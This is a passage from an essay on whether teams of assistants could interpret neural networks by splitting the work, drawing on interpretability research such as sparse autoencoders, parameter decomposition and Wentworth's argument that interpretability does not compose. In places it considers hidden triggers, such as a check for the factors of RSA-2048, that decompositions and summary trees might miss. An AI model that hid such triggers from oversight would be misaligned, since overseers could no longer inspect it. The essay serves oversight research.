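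| By rival hypothesis | One guess, such as "it checks whether an x has appeared yet", and the means to test it | The guess is false, because c, x, a would then give 0, 1, 1. |
| By level of description | The vectors inside the original Tracr version | The mark and the fraction each have one of the vector's 14 numbers to themselves. |

If Ines divides the work by kind of input, she can get a formula that predicts every output without anyone examining the network's internals. That would meet the prediction standard but not the mechanism standard. The method also works only if she thinks of every kind of input that matters, and nobody would think to assign "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048".

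Rival hypotheses are easy to assign to assistants, because an assistant can test one without knowing about the others. But if the right hypothesis isn't among them, the assistants will correctly reject them all, and Ines will learn only what the network doesn't do. Checks are also easy to assign, because someone who has Mira's claim about the MLP layer can design a patching test for it without knowing how she arrived at it.

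Two assistants working at different levels of description can seem to disagree when both are right. Lindner and colleagues compiled a network that sorts numbers, then trained a compressed version of it that sorted almost perfectly. The original recorded each number's destination with a separate slot for every possible position, while the compressed network seemed to record it as a single quantity. An assistant describing the algorithm would say that the two networks work in the same way, but one describing the vectors would say that they work differently. Whoever combines these reports has to know how the levels correspond.

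### A tangled network

To test whether assistants can divide the investigation when the network itself doesn't divide, we need a tangled network, and frac_prevs is surprisingly hard to tangle. Lindner and colleagues compressed its vectors from 14 numbers to 6 without hurting its performance. When they examined a version with 8 numbers, they found that the compression had mostly discarded what the task didn't need, such as which letter other than "x" was present, and that the mark and the fraction still had mostly separate places. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a similar result for networks that sort or reverse a sequence. When compressed past a certain point, these networks failed rather than packing in more features than their vectors had room for.

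Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) provide a better case in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it learned to do so perfectly. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, in which case some layer should hold the sum of the first two as a single quantity.

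The researchers tested such guesses by patching. For example, suppose the network is working on 2 + 3 + 4. They also run it on 5 + 1 + 7, take the activity that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers (6), and insert it into the original run. If the guess is right, the network should now answer 6 + 4 = 10. A guess's score is the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer. For each guess and each layer, the researchers used a training procedure to search for the directions in the activations that gave the best score.

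In the first four layers, the network held the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 it held only the total. The change between these layers was gradual. The guess that the network had added the first two numbers scored better than the guesses about other pairs, but it was never fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that in these layers the network holds different quantities for different inputs. So the network doesn't seem to add the first two numbers in one layer and the third in another.

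But a tree of assistants could have done this investigation. There were seven guesses (one for each number on its own, one for each pair and one for the total) and 12 layers, which makes 84 questions. Each assistant could test one guess at one layer and report a single percentage. Someone who read all 84 percentages would see the gradual change without looking at any activations.

Pîslar and colleagues then divided the problem by input as well. They matched each input to a guess that fitted it and left some inputs with no account of the steps in between. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the explanation became. The tangle made the result patchier but didn't prevent them from dividing the investigation. They could say roughly when the numbers merge, but the percentages don't show how the network merges them.

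The first of the four claims behind the factored cognition hypothesis, that the network has separable parts, now looks slightly too strong. The hypothesis only needs questions that assistants can answer separately. Separable parts are the most obvious source of such questions, and may be the only good source if someone wants the full mechanism, but a network without them might still be understood this way.

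### A tidy network that needs an idea

A network can also have cleanly separated parts that nobody knows how to ask about. The sorting network that Lindner and colleagues compiled is a mild example. Its first attention head and MLP layer count, for each number in the input, how many of the others are smaller. Given 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. Another head then moves each number to the place given by its count, so the 1 comes first and the 3 comes last. An assistant who studies only the counting could describe it correctly without realising that each count is also a place in the sorted list. Most people who read reports on both steps would probably notice this, since sorting is familiar.

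The modular addition network is harder, because waves are a much less obvious idea. Suppose each of its neurons handles a wave of a single frequency, so the network divides cleanly into parts. If the person at the top asks one assistant per neuron which pairs of numbers activate it, they will get back a correct table for every neuron. But even thousands of questions like "What does neuron 212 respond to?" wouldn't lead anyone to ask about waves.

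So clean parts guarantee that assistants can answer certain questions separately, but they don't guarantee that these are the right questions.

### How much reaches the top

Ines had only two reports to read. In a larger tree, suppose each reader reads ten reports, and there are four levels of readers above the assistants who examine the network directly. Those assistants then write 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 reports. If every report is 300 words long, the assistants' reports contain 3 million words, and the person at the top reads ten reports totaling 3,000 words, a thousandth as many.

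At 250 words a minute, the top reader needs 12 minutes, which fits within the 15 minutes that Ought allows its workers. Reading all the bottom reports would take 200 hours. A tree is attractive because another level of readers would let it cover ten times as much of the network, and the top reader would still need only 12 minutes.

But each reader has to condense 3,000 words into 300. This happens three times before anything reaches the top, so on average a 300-word report from the bottom shrinks to 30 words, then to 3, and then to about a third of a word. That does little harm if the reports are similar, since "nearly all of these heads copy the previous word" can summarize a thousand of them. An unusual report is more likely to get lost. If one assistant finds a component that checks for the factors of RSA-2048, and each of the three readers on the way up has a 90 per cent chance of mentioning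 it, the person at the top has only about a 73 per cent chance of hearing of it. They could ask to see the original report, but only if they had some reason to.

It's even harder to get two related reports to the same reader. Ines found the fraction because she read Mira's and Tom's reports together. But 10,000 reports make about 50 million pairs, and each of the 1,000 readers on the lowest level sees only 45 of them, so fewer than one pair in a thousand is read in full by a single reader. For the other pairs, a reader sees at most summaries of the two reports together. If Mira and Tom worked in distant branches, the reader above them both might learn only that "some early layers mark letters" and "some later heads take averages", and would need a good guess to get from there to the fraction of "x".

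Whoever designs the tree can improve these odds by putting related components next to each other. But that requires knowing which components are related, which is part of what the investigation is supposed to find out.

### The trivial split

One way to divide the work always succeeds. Each assistant at the bottom multiplies two numbers, and the readers above add up the results and apply the network's simple functions. The small transformer that Christiano and colleagues used has about 19 million weights in the layers that read the input, so a tree with ten branches at every level would need about eight levels to process one position of the text. The tree would produce exactly the same output as the network, and every assistant would completely understand their own job.

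The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes philosophical precedents for this idea. Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a computer program that a person carries out by hand. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined looking inside a machine that seems to perceive things, and wrote that one would find only parts that work on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz wanted to show that no machine could have a mind. The objection to the trivial split is only that the assistants could carry out the entire calculation without anyone learning why the network wrote "March".

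Explanatory faithfulness, the measure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, doesn't separate a good explanation from one that includes every detail or one that includes none. If the person at the top offered the complete list of multiplications as an explanation, it would accurately describe how the network arrived at "March", and it would score perfectly because its intermediate results are the network's own activations. An explanation with no detail can also score perfectly. In the addition experiment, the guess about the total was completely accurate at every layer, because it was only that the layer contains whatever the network needs for its answer. Pîslar and colleagues call an account with no internal structure trivially faithful.

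So the hypothesis needs another condition. One candidate is that an explanation should save work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this for small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to prove as much, using as little calculation as possible:

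- Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, and takes about 140 trillion operations. This is the trivial split applied to every input.
- A proof that uses some of the network's structure, including the fact that the order of the four numbers hardly matters, takes about 34 million operations. It guarantees an accuracy of about 95 per cent.
- A proof that relies on more of the mechanism, in which the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it, takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only about 70 per cent.

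Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding. By this standard the trivial split is worthless, because it doesn't shorten the proof. But requiring a proof would also rule out many explanations that are true but rough. If nobody knows how small errors in different components combine, a proof has to cover the worst possible combination. As a result, some of their proofs guaranteed an accuracy close to zero for networks that were almost never wrong.

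The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has looked for something between a proof and an explanation in ordinary language. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations and a way of scoring them. Roughly, the score adds the surprise in the explanation's own details to the surprise that remains about the network's behaviour given the explanation. A list of millions of unexplained multiplications would score badly.

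In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the task is to estimate a network's average output over all possible inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on a random sample of inputs, so the question is whether an explanation of the network can do as well. The comparison is especially useful for rare disasters. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Ten thousand random runs will almost certainly miss that input, and having a tree carry out each run by hand won't help. Someone who understood what triggers the catastrophe could estimate how often it will happen.

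These proposals all require an explanation to cover many inputs at once. The arithmetic for the input c, x, a doesn't help with x, x, b, x, but anyone who knows that frac_prevs marks each "x" and averages the marks so far can work out in their head that the outputs will be 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. They can also predict that if a researcher makes all the marks the same, the outputs will no longer depend on the letters.

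This isn't quite enough, because a smaller network trained to imitate the original could cover many inputs and save work but be just as opaque. People should be able to use the explanation without running either network, though they may need fresh assistants to look things up.

Even then there is another trivial method, in which a tree writes out every possible 300-word explanation, tests each against the network and keeps the best. If a short explanation existed, the tree would find it without anyone having to think of it. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10⁹⁰⁰ candidates, so a tree with ten branches at each node would need 900 levels. The only objection to this method is the size of the tree, so the hypothesis has to include a budget.

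With these additions, the claim is that assistants who each see only a small part of the problem can together produce a correct account of why a network behaves as it does, within a realistic budget. The account would cover a stated range of inputs and let people predict outputs and the effects of interventions with far less work than running the network.

This version of the hypothesis is harder to defend because it now excludes the methods that are guaranteed to work here, which are simulating the network and trying every explanation. Ought's point that a large enough tree can carry out any algorithm is therefore less reassuring, since it was reassuring partly because it seemed to guarantee that some method would work.

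## Whether networks have parts that can be understood separately

Separable parts would give assistants many questions that they could answer alone, but in most systems the parts affect one another at least a little. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak but not negligible.

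Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between the rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles, at 22 and 18 degrees, and the room next door has two at 12 and 8. After a few hours, the cubicles in the first room are all at about 20 degrees and those in the second at about 10. After several days, the whole building is close to 15. Each room is almost unaffected by the other over a few hours, and over several days the only thing about the other room that matters is its average temperature.

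Simon developed the mathematics with Albert Ando. If P is a table of how strongly each element affects every other, the system is nearly decomposable when

P = P* + εC

where P* contains only interactions within parts, C contains the remaining interactions, and ε is a small number.

An assistant forecasting one room's temperature for the week would need just one number from the assistant studying the room next door. A question tree would work well on a network whose parts interacted this little, because short reports would be enough. But a transformer's design doesn't make it nearly decomposable. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its result to vectors that all later layers read, so any component could strongly affect any later one. If a trained network is nearly decomposable, training made it so, and its parts may not be heads or layers.

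### Olah's argument about variables

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, argued in 2022 that people can't understand a network at all unless its activations divide into meaningful pieces. His argument, from *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a computer program that someone is trying to reverse-engineer:

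1. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one at a time, because their number grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten words.
2. The weights, like the code of a program, are a finite description of what happens on all of those inputs. People should therefore try to understand the weights.
3. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so it means nothing to someone who doesn't know what those activations represent. In the same way, the line "y = x + 5" is uninformative until the reader knows what x and y are.
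4. The activations form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and going through all its possible values is as hopeless as going through the inputs.
5. So people have to break the activations into variables that they can understand independently, as a reverse engineer does with a computer's memory.

One objection to the first step is that only realistic inputs matter. Olah once found this promising, but he points out that realistic inputs also vary in a huge number of ways. In almost any photograph, for instance, another object could have been entering from any side. He also allows an exception to the argument for transformers with only attention layers, where researchers can sometimes describe every operation in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, without needing variables in between.

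The argument is about what understanding requires, and it doesn't show that networks meet the requirement. It also seems to apply mainly to full accounts of a mechanism, since Pîslar and colleagues learned something about how GPT-2 small adds without finding such variables.

Olah's variables can depend heavily on one another, unlike Simon's parts. Nearly every cell in a company's budget spreadsheet may depend on many others, so the spreadsheet isn't nearly decomposable, but people can follow it because each column has a heading. Olah says that modularity makes a program easier to understand, but that understanding it at all requires variables with coherent meanings. If somebody could label a network's features, each assistant could take a single weight and ask why it connects one feature to another.

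### Superposition

Understanding a network would be easy to divide into separate questions if each neuron represented one feature. Olah gives a reason to expect this to some extent: the activation function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons convenient for representing features. But a network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so not every feature can have its own neuron.

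Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to record three features of a word: whether it names a month, a chess move or a Welsh village. The network can give each feature a direction, with equal angles between them:

- month: (1, 0)
- chess move: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Welsh village: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

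| Features present | Activations | Month reading | Chess reading | Village reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Month and chess move | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes out perfectly. Two together come out at half strength, and all three cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in one word in a hundred, two or more coincide in only about three words in 10,000, so the network gains a third feature while rarely making these errors.

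An assistant who studied only the first activation would find that it goes up for months and down for both chess moves and Welsh villages, so it isn't a useful variable. The three directions would be useful variables, and they interact weakly, as Simon's parts do, but only because the features rarely appear together. In a history of chess in Wales, the directions for chess moves and Welsh villages would interfere with each other much more often, so a description that is accurate on ordinary text could fail there.

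### Sparse autoencoders

To find such directions in a real network, researchers can train a second, simpler network called a *sparse autoencoder* on the activations of one layer. It converts each activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the vector as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using many latents at once. In the example above, most activation vectors lie along one of three lines, so the penalty is lowest with one latent for each line. The autoencoder would separate months, chess moves and Welsh villages without being given those categories. An assistant could then take one latent, read the passages that activate it most, and propose a name for it.

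The sum never matches x exactly. To see how much the error matters, researchers put the rebuilt activations into the original model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test in which activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced those of one layer of GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training. Replacing the activations of several layers, as a study of a whole circuit might require, could make its predictions even worse.

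Some ways of reporting an autoencoder's error make it look small. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2, rises to 3 when the autoencoder's output replaces a layer's activations, and rises to 12 when those activations are deleted. The autoencoder has "recovered" 90 per cent of the difference between 12 and 2, but a prediction error of 3 may be typical of a model that has had very little training. What the autoencoder misses is not part of any latent, so if each assistant in a team studies one latent, nobody studies what was missed.

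The number of parts also depends on the size of the autoencoder. In a larger one, a latent for "dogs" may split into several for particular breeds or contexts, and in the extreme case each training example could have its own latent. Braun and colleagues saw such splitting in *transcoders*, which resemble autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. If a tree had a separate question for every latent, a hundred assistants might report on what the network treats as a single thing.

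### A case in which the features don't add up

An autoencoder assumes the activations are a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength. Lucius Bushnaq, of the interpretability company Goodfire, has described an imaginary network in which this is false even though a later layer can read every feature along a direction.

The network recognises 1,000 animals and represents them in a space of 50 dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of them. Some circuits use an animal's identity, for example to recall facts about elephants, while others use its attributes, such as to work out that a furry animal in the room may trouble someone with an allergy.

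The problem shows up with just two attributes. Suppose the direction for "bear" is 0.6 of furriness and 0.8 of size, so that the activations for a bear are (0.6, 0.8). A circuit that stores facts about bears reads along the bear direction and gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Other circuits read a furriness of 0.6 and a size of 0.8. All three readings are correct, and the network uses all three. But adding the three features at those strengths gives

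1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)

which is twice the real activations. An autoencoder could halve every strength to make the sum correct, but then its latents would no longer match the quantities that the circuits use.

It could also list only the animals or only the attributes. If it lists the animals, a circuit that reads "size" appears to have a thousand small connections, one for each animal. If it lists the attributes, a circuit that recalls a fact about elephants appears to have fifty, one for each attribute. Either way, some assistants would have to explain many small connections in a circuit that does something simple.

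Someone could object that the attributes are the real features and the animals are just bundles of them, since the network can't represent an elephant apart from its size, colour and so on. Bushnaq answers that the elephant direction is still special because particular circuits read it, and that a description in terms of attributes would hide this. People could describe any network in terms of its neurons, but that doesn't make neurons the right units.

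The example is invented, and nobody knows how common such arrangements are in language models. Bushnaq expects them to be common because there is little reason for different circuits to use the same set of directions. He proposes dividing the weights into simple circuits first, then seeing which directions those circuits read.

### Dividing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* tries to do this. In its first form, from early 2025, each part was a complete set of weights as large as the network itself, which took far too much memory for anything but toy models. A version from later that year divided each table of weights W into much smaller pieces:

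W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u. The bear circuit and the size circuit could therefore be separate subcomponents with overlapping reading directions, and those directions need not add up to the activations.

A table of weights has endless divisions of this kind, just as 10 is 7 + 3 and also 6 + 4. Goodfire's 2026 method, called VPD, narrows them down by training the subcomponents to meet four conditions:

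- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each is as simple as possible.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the idea with factual knowledge. A model's weights may record that Paris is the capital of France, but removing that record shouldn't do any harm on a text unrelated to Paris.

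During training, a second network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each word. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, and check that the model still gives nearly the same output. This means a subcomponent must stay intact if g is 1, but can be removed fully, partly or not at all if g is 0. The researchers choose some values of m at random, and use a search procedure to find others that change the output as much as possible.

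The words "any combination" make the test stricter. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score for the word "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test might count both as irrelevant. But removing either one alone changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The condition also rules out a decomposition that just memorises an answer for each input, because the memorised answers for other inputs would interfere whenever the researchers left them on.

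Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert words to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the method used only about 10,000, and on average about 205 mattered at each position in the text. When they allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number used didn't noticeably change. So unlike with transcoders, the number of parts doesn't seem to depend on how many the researchers allow.

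Some of these parts span several attention heads. In the second layer, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous word, and several others also attend to recent words. Braun and colleagues traced this to one pair of subcomponents that spans the heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent words collapsed in every head where it had been substantial. An assistant who studied only one head would have seen a fragment of this mechanism, mixed with fragments of others.

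### How good the new parts are

The subcomponents leave a lot unexplained. When the researchers kept only those with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its original training. This is much more impressive than the similar figure for GPT-4 because it comes from dividing a whole model rather than one layer, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

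A smaller example better shows what the missing part might contain. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The researchers found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 on their own. Four of them pass along to the next word the information that a princess is female, and two respond to "lost" by making pronouns such as "her" more likely. An assistant could explain all this in two sentences.

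But when the search procedure could remove the most damaging combination of other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her", but they can't suppress the parts of the network that would produce other words. Braun and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents to keep the probability at 0.443 under a similar attack, and they don't try to explain all 150.

Even the full decomposition fails when the researchers search for ways to change the model's outputs by ablating supposedly unimportant subcomponents. On a scale where 0 means no change, the outputs moved by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320. The researchers argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong aim, since a search can exploit accidental noise in circuits the model isn't using. They suggest requiring only enough robustness to cover the ablations people will actually want to perform.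 That seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but less so for an overseer looking for behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

The best evidence that some of the parts are real comes from a version that covers only chosen inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) studied a 12-layer model's response to two lines of Python code. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for these software packages. They chose two pairs of subcomponents and, within each pair, swapped the directions that the subcomponents write. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

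Training had not rewarded the subcomponents for working after such an exchange, so it was a real test of what they do. Vigouroux and Sharkey admit that short memorised phrases are an easy case. In another experiment, they extracted 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages. These predicted CSS nearly as well as the whole model does and failed on everything else. But the researchers couldn't delete CSS from the model by removing them all, because many also help with other text.

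Larger models may be harder to divide. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one table of weights from each of three models. A language model judge read four passages on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The judge was right 37 per cent of the time on GPT-2 small, but on two models with billions of weights, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, it was right only 20 and 22 per cent of the time.

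Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each subcomponent to a feature in the activations, scored 62 and 57 per cent on the two larger models. However, they were comparing a rival with their own method, and VPD may need more careful tuning at that size. Their method drops the condition about removing any combination of inactive subcomponents, because including it had mixed or negative effects. Its parts are easier to name, but without that condition it is less certain that the parts treated as unimportant really are.

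### Training a network to have parts

Developers could train a network with fewer connections instead of trying to untangle an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero. A neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

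The researchers gave the models simple tasks and, for each task, deleted as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit left for this task has two neurons in the first layer and one small piece of an attention head in a later layer. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other records whether it is single or double. The attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model can do the task with only these connections, and it fails without them.

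An assistant could check every connection in that circuit in an afternoon. But a network can have few connections per neuron without being nearly decomposable. If each neuron connects to 30 others, it can affect up to 900 neurons in two steps and 27,000 in three, and some of those effects may be strong. The researchers could only partly explain a slightly harder behaviour, tracking the type of a variable in a program, and large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

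At a given size, making a model sparser by setting more of its weights to zero simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger sparse models can improve both, but OpenAI acknowledges that sparse models are inefficient to train and that ordinary ones are fundamentally more efficient to use. This matters for Hubinger's plans, which need a model that is both competitive and transparent. The quotation-mark circuit shows that a network can have parts that can be understood separately, but an overseer may have to inspect a network that its developers didn't make sparse.

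### Whether there is a true set of parts

If a network had one true set of parts, two runs of the same method should both find it. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when Goodfire's researchers repeated the full decomposition from a different random start, the closest matches between the two sets of subcomponents had an average similarity of about 0.5. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones usually much closer to 0. The runs on just the two Python lines matched more closely, especially in what the subcomponents read. The differences may have several causes, but for now two teams of assistants could receive noticeably different sets of parts for the same network.

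Lee Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, doesn't assume that true parts exist. In the technical-report version of the Goodfire paper, he, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) call subcomponents that met their conditions strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this first requires accepting the philosophical claim that networks other than toy ones have such mechanisms. If they don't, researchers can only look for a division that is useful for some purpose.

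Factored cognition could still work in that case. A government can divide a country into counties to collect taxes and into river basins to prevent floods, and neither is the true division. Assistants likewise need parts that they can describe accurately enough to predict what interventions will do. The exchange of "np" and "pd" passed that test, whether or not the subcomponents were the only correct ones. But someone has to choose a division that suits the question, and if assistants on two branches of a tree use different divisions, their reports can't be directly combined.

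For now, the claim that networks have separable parts has good support for a few narrow behaviours in small models. For whole networks it is still mostly a hope, and what an assistant could study depends on the method:

| Division | What one assistant could receive | What would belong to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and heads | A neuron or head, perhaps with several unrelated jobs | Mechanisms that span several heads |
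| Sparse autoencoder | A latent and the passages that activate it | The error in the rebuilt activations |
| Parameter decomposition | A subcomponent, with what it reads, what it writes and where it matters | Any weights that the subcomponents fail to reproduce |
| Targeted decomposition | The same, but only for the chosen inputs | Everything the network uses only on other inputs |
| Weight-sparse network | A neuron and its few dozen connections | Nothing in principle, though most of the network is still unexplained |

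The leftovers could contain what an overseer is looking for. Autoencoders and parameter decomposition find parts by examining what the network does on a large collection of text. Suppose the weights include a check for the factors of RSA-2048, and the factors never appear in that text. The check would never affect an output, so nothing in the decomposition's training would favor giving it its own subcomponent. It might end up in the leftover weights, which an assistant would receive as one undivided block. In a weight-sparse network, an assistant could still ask about the check's connections, but they would be lost if a researcher deleted everything that familiar tasks don't need.

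## Whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Even if researchers find good parts for a network and assistants describe every part correctly, someone still has to turn the descriptions into an explanation of what the network does. With frac_prevs this took one step, since an average of ones and zeros is the fraction of ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that in general nobody should count on this step.

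### The argument from transistors

Wentworth understands transistors well enough for digital circuits, where a high voltage at one terminal lets current flow between the other two and a low voltage stops it. He also knows how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code and a compiler, and program and train a neural network from scratch. So he understands every piece of the machine that runs a network and how the pieces connect, but he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. He concludes that interpretability is not *composable*, meaning that someone can understand all the pieces of a system and how they fit together without understanding the system.

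He makes the same point about safety. He could watch one logic gate while a computer runs a program and confirm that the gate does nothing suspicious. Even if a person watched every gate, the program could still be malicious.

Wentworth aims the argument at two proposals. One is to hire ten thousand interpretability researchers and give each one a small circuit from a network. The other is factored cognition, where someone breaks a problem into pieces small enough to oversee. Smaller pieces are easier to understand, but there are more of them to put together, and he thinks this is the central problem.

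The argument shows that understanding a system's parts and their connections doesn't always mean understanding the system, since one counterexample is enough to refute that general rule. But some way of dividing a network might still lead to an understanding of it.

Transistors are also an especially unhelpful choice of parts. A transistor works the same way whatever program the computer is running, so a description of one contains nothing specific to this network. Everything specific to the network is in its weights. A researcher has to study those weights to describe what an attention head does, so ten thousand reports on heads would contain a lot about the network. The transistor example doesn't show whether they would contain enough to explain the whole.

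### Factories, software and armies

Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition wouldn't disagree with Wentworth's conclusion. They only believe that people can *choose* to build an understandable whole from understandable pieces. His examples of people already doing this were semiconductor factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of soldiers. Vendrov agreed that combining the pieces is the central problem, but he saw it as engineering more than research, because these examples show that people collectively know how to do it. He was more worried that systems nobody understands might be just as powerful and much easier to build.

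Another commenter doubted that people understand these examples so well. People have a rough account of how an army or a large program works, but they can't derive solid guarantees from it, and big problems result. They also have a rough account of neural networks, which is that the networks learn.

A further difference, which seems more important, is that people designed the Linux kernel so that other people could follow it. The programmers agree on how one part may use another, and they can reject code that breaks the agreement. But nothing in ordinary training stops a network's later layers from relying on accidental side effects of earlier ones. Vendrov's examples are therefore more encouraging for building an AI system out of understandable pieces than for explaining a network that already exists. They do suggest that a large investigation can be orderly, since people design investigations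 too.

A third commenter suggested that the transistor example settles only the extreme case, and that at intermediate sizes the result depends on how many pieces there are and how good the *interfaces* between them are. An interface is the information about one piece that another needs in order to work with it. If the interfaces are good and there are few strange interactions, people might safely combine many pieces.

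### Words as an interface

Assistants in a question tree communicate mostly in natural language. The same commenter guessed that people who are optimistic about HCH think language is a good interface, and that Wentworth doesn't. Wentworth called this a good description, and said language seemed to him so obviously leaky and lossy that he had never considered that others might think it a good interface.

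Someone objected that losing detail is the point of an abstraction. This seems right for frac_prevs, where "marks each x" was more useful to Ines than the vectors would have been. Wentworth accepts that words usually pick out sensible concepts, and says that coordination rarely fails because people mean different things by "tree", and much more often because a client fails to explain to a seller what they want.

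In a separate exchange about why bureaucracies fail, he added that a question put into English is already a stand-in for the real question. Even if a boss explains a whole, undivided problem to the staff in reasonable detail, they may still solve the wrong problem. He thinks good interfaces are scarce because new ways of splitting problems neatly are hard to discover.

A defender of HCH answered that its workers could correct such misunderstandings. They could pass along pointers to the higher-level question so that anyone in doubt could look up the context, ask about ambiguities at every step, and give the same question to several teams. The defender also thought bureaucracies make a poor comparison because their members don't share the same values. Wentworth had already said that real bureaucracies fail even though most people in them mean well.

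Assistants can explain a network with numbers, or with a short program that the reader can run, rather than relying on ordinary language. In Khan and colleagues' study, the phrase "computes the running fraction" hid a mistake, whereas "averages the marks so far, with equal weights" would have given the reader something to calculate with. Wentworth's complaint therefore seems strongest near the top of the tree, where the question may be as vague as "Is this model deceptive?", and weaker near the bottom, where assistants can exchange measurements. But accurate measurements can also combine into a false explanation.

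### Two reports of "no role"

Suppose two heads in the birthday model both copy "March", and the next layer needs it from only one of them. Mira studies the first head and Tom studies the second.

| First head | Second head | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | March |
| Ablated | Working | March |
| Working | Ablated | March |
| Ablated | Ablated | Not March |

Mira and Tom each ablate the head they are studying, see that the answer doesn't change, and report that the head has no role. Ines reads both reports and wrongly predicts that the model would still answer "March" with both heads ablated. Neither Mira nor Tom saw the last row, which shows that case.

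Both of them measured correctly, but they wrongly concluded from "ablating this head alone changes nothing" that "this head has no role". If they had reported only the measurements, Ines would have had two true statements but still wouldn't have known where "March" came from.

They could also have run the opposite test, ablating the other head to see whether their own is enough. Each would have found that it is, and Ines could have worked out that the heads can replace each other. But some models need both heads, perhaps because one finds the name and the other copies the month. In such a model, each would find that their own head is not enough, and only ordinary ablation would show that both matter. Running both tests works for two heads, but it works less well for a head that depends on twenty others, because that head may do nothing when a researcher tests it without them.

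### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a real case of this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Its average preference, measured by the *logit difference* (its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one), was 3.56.

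Their explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and has three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads pass this on, so that the heads in the last step pay less attention to "John".
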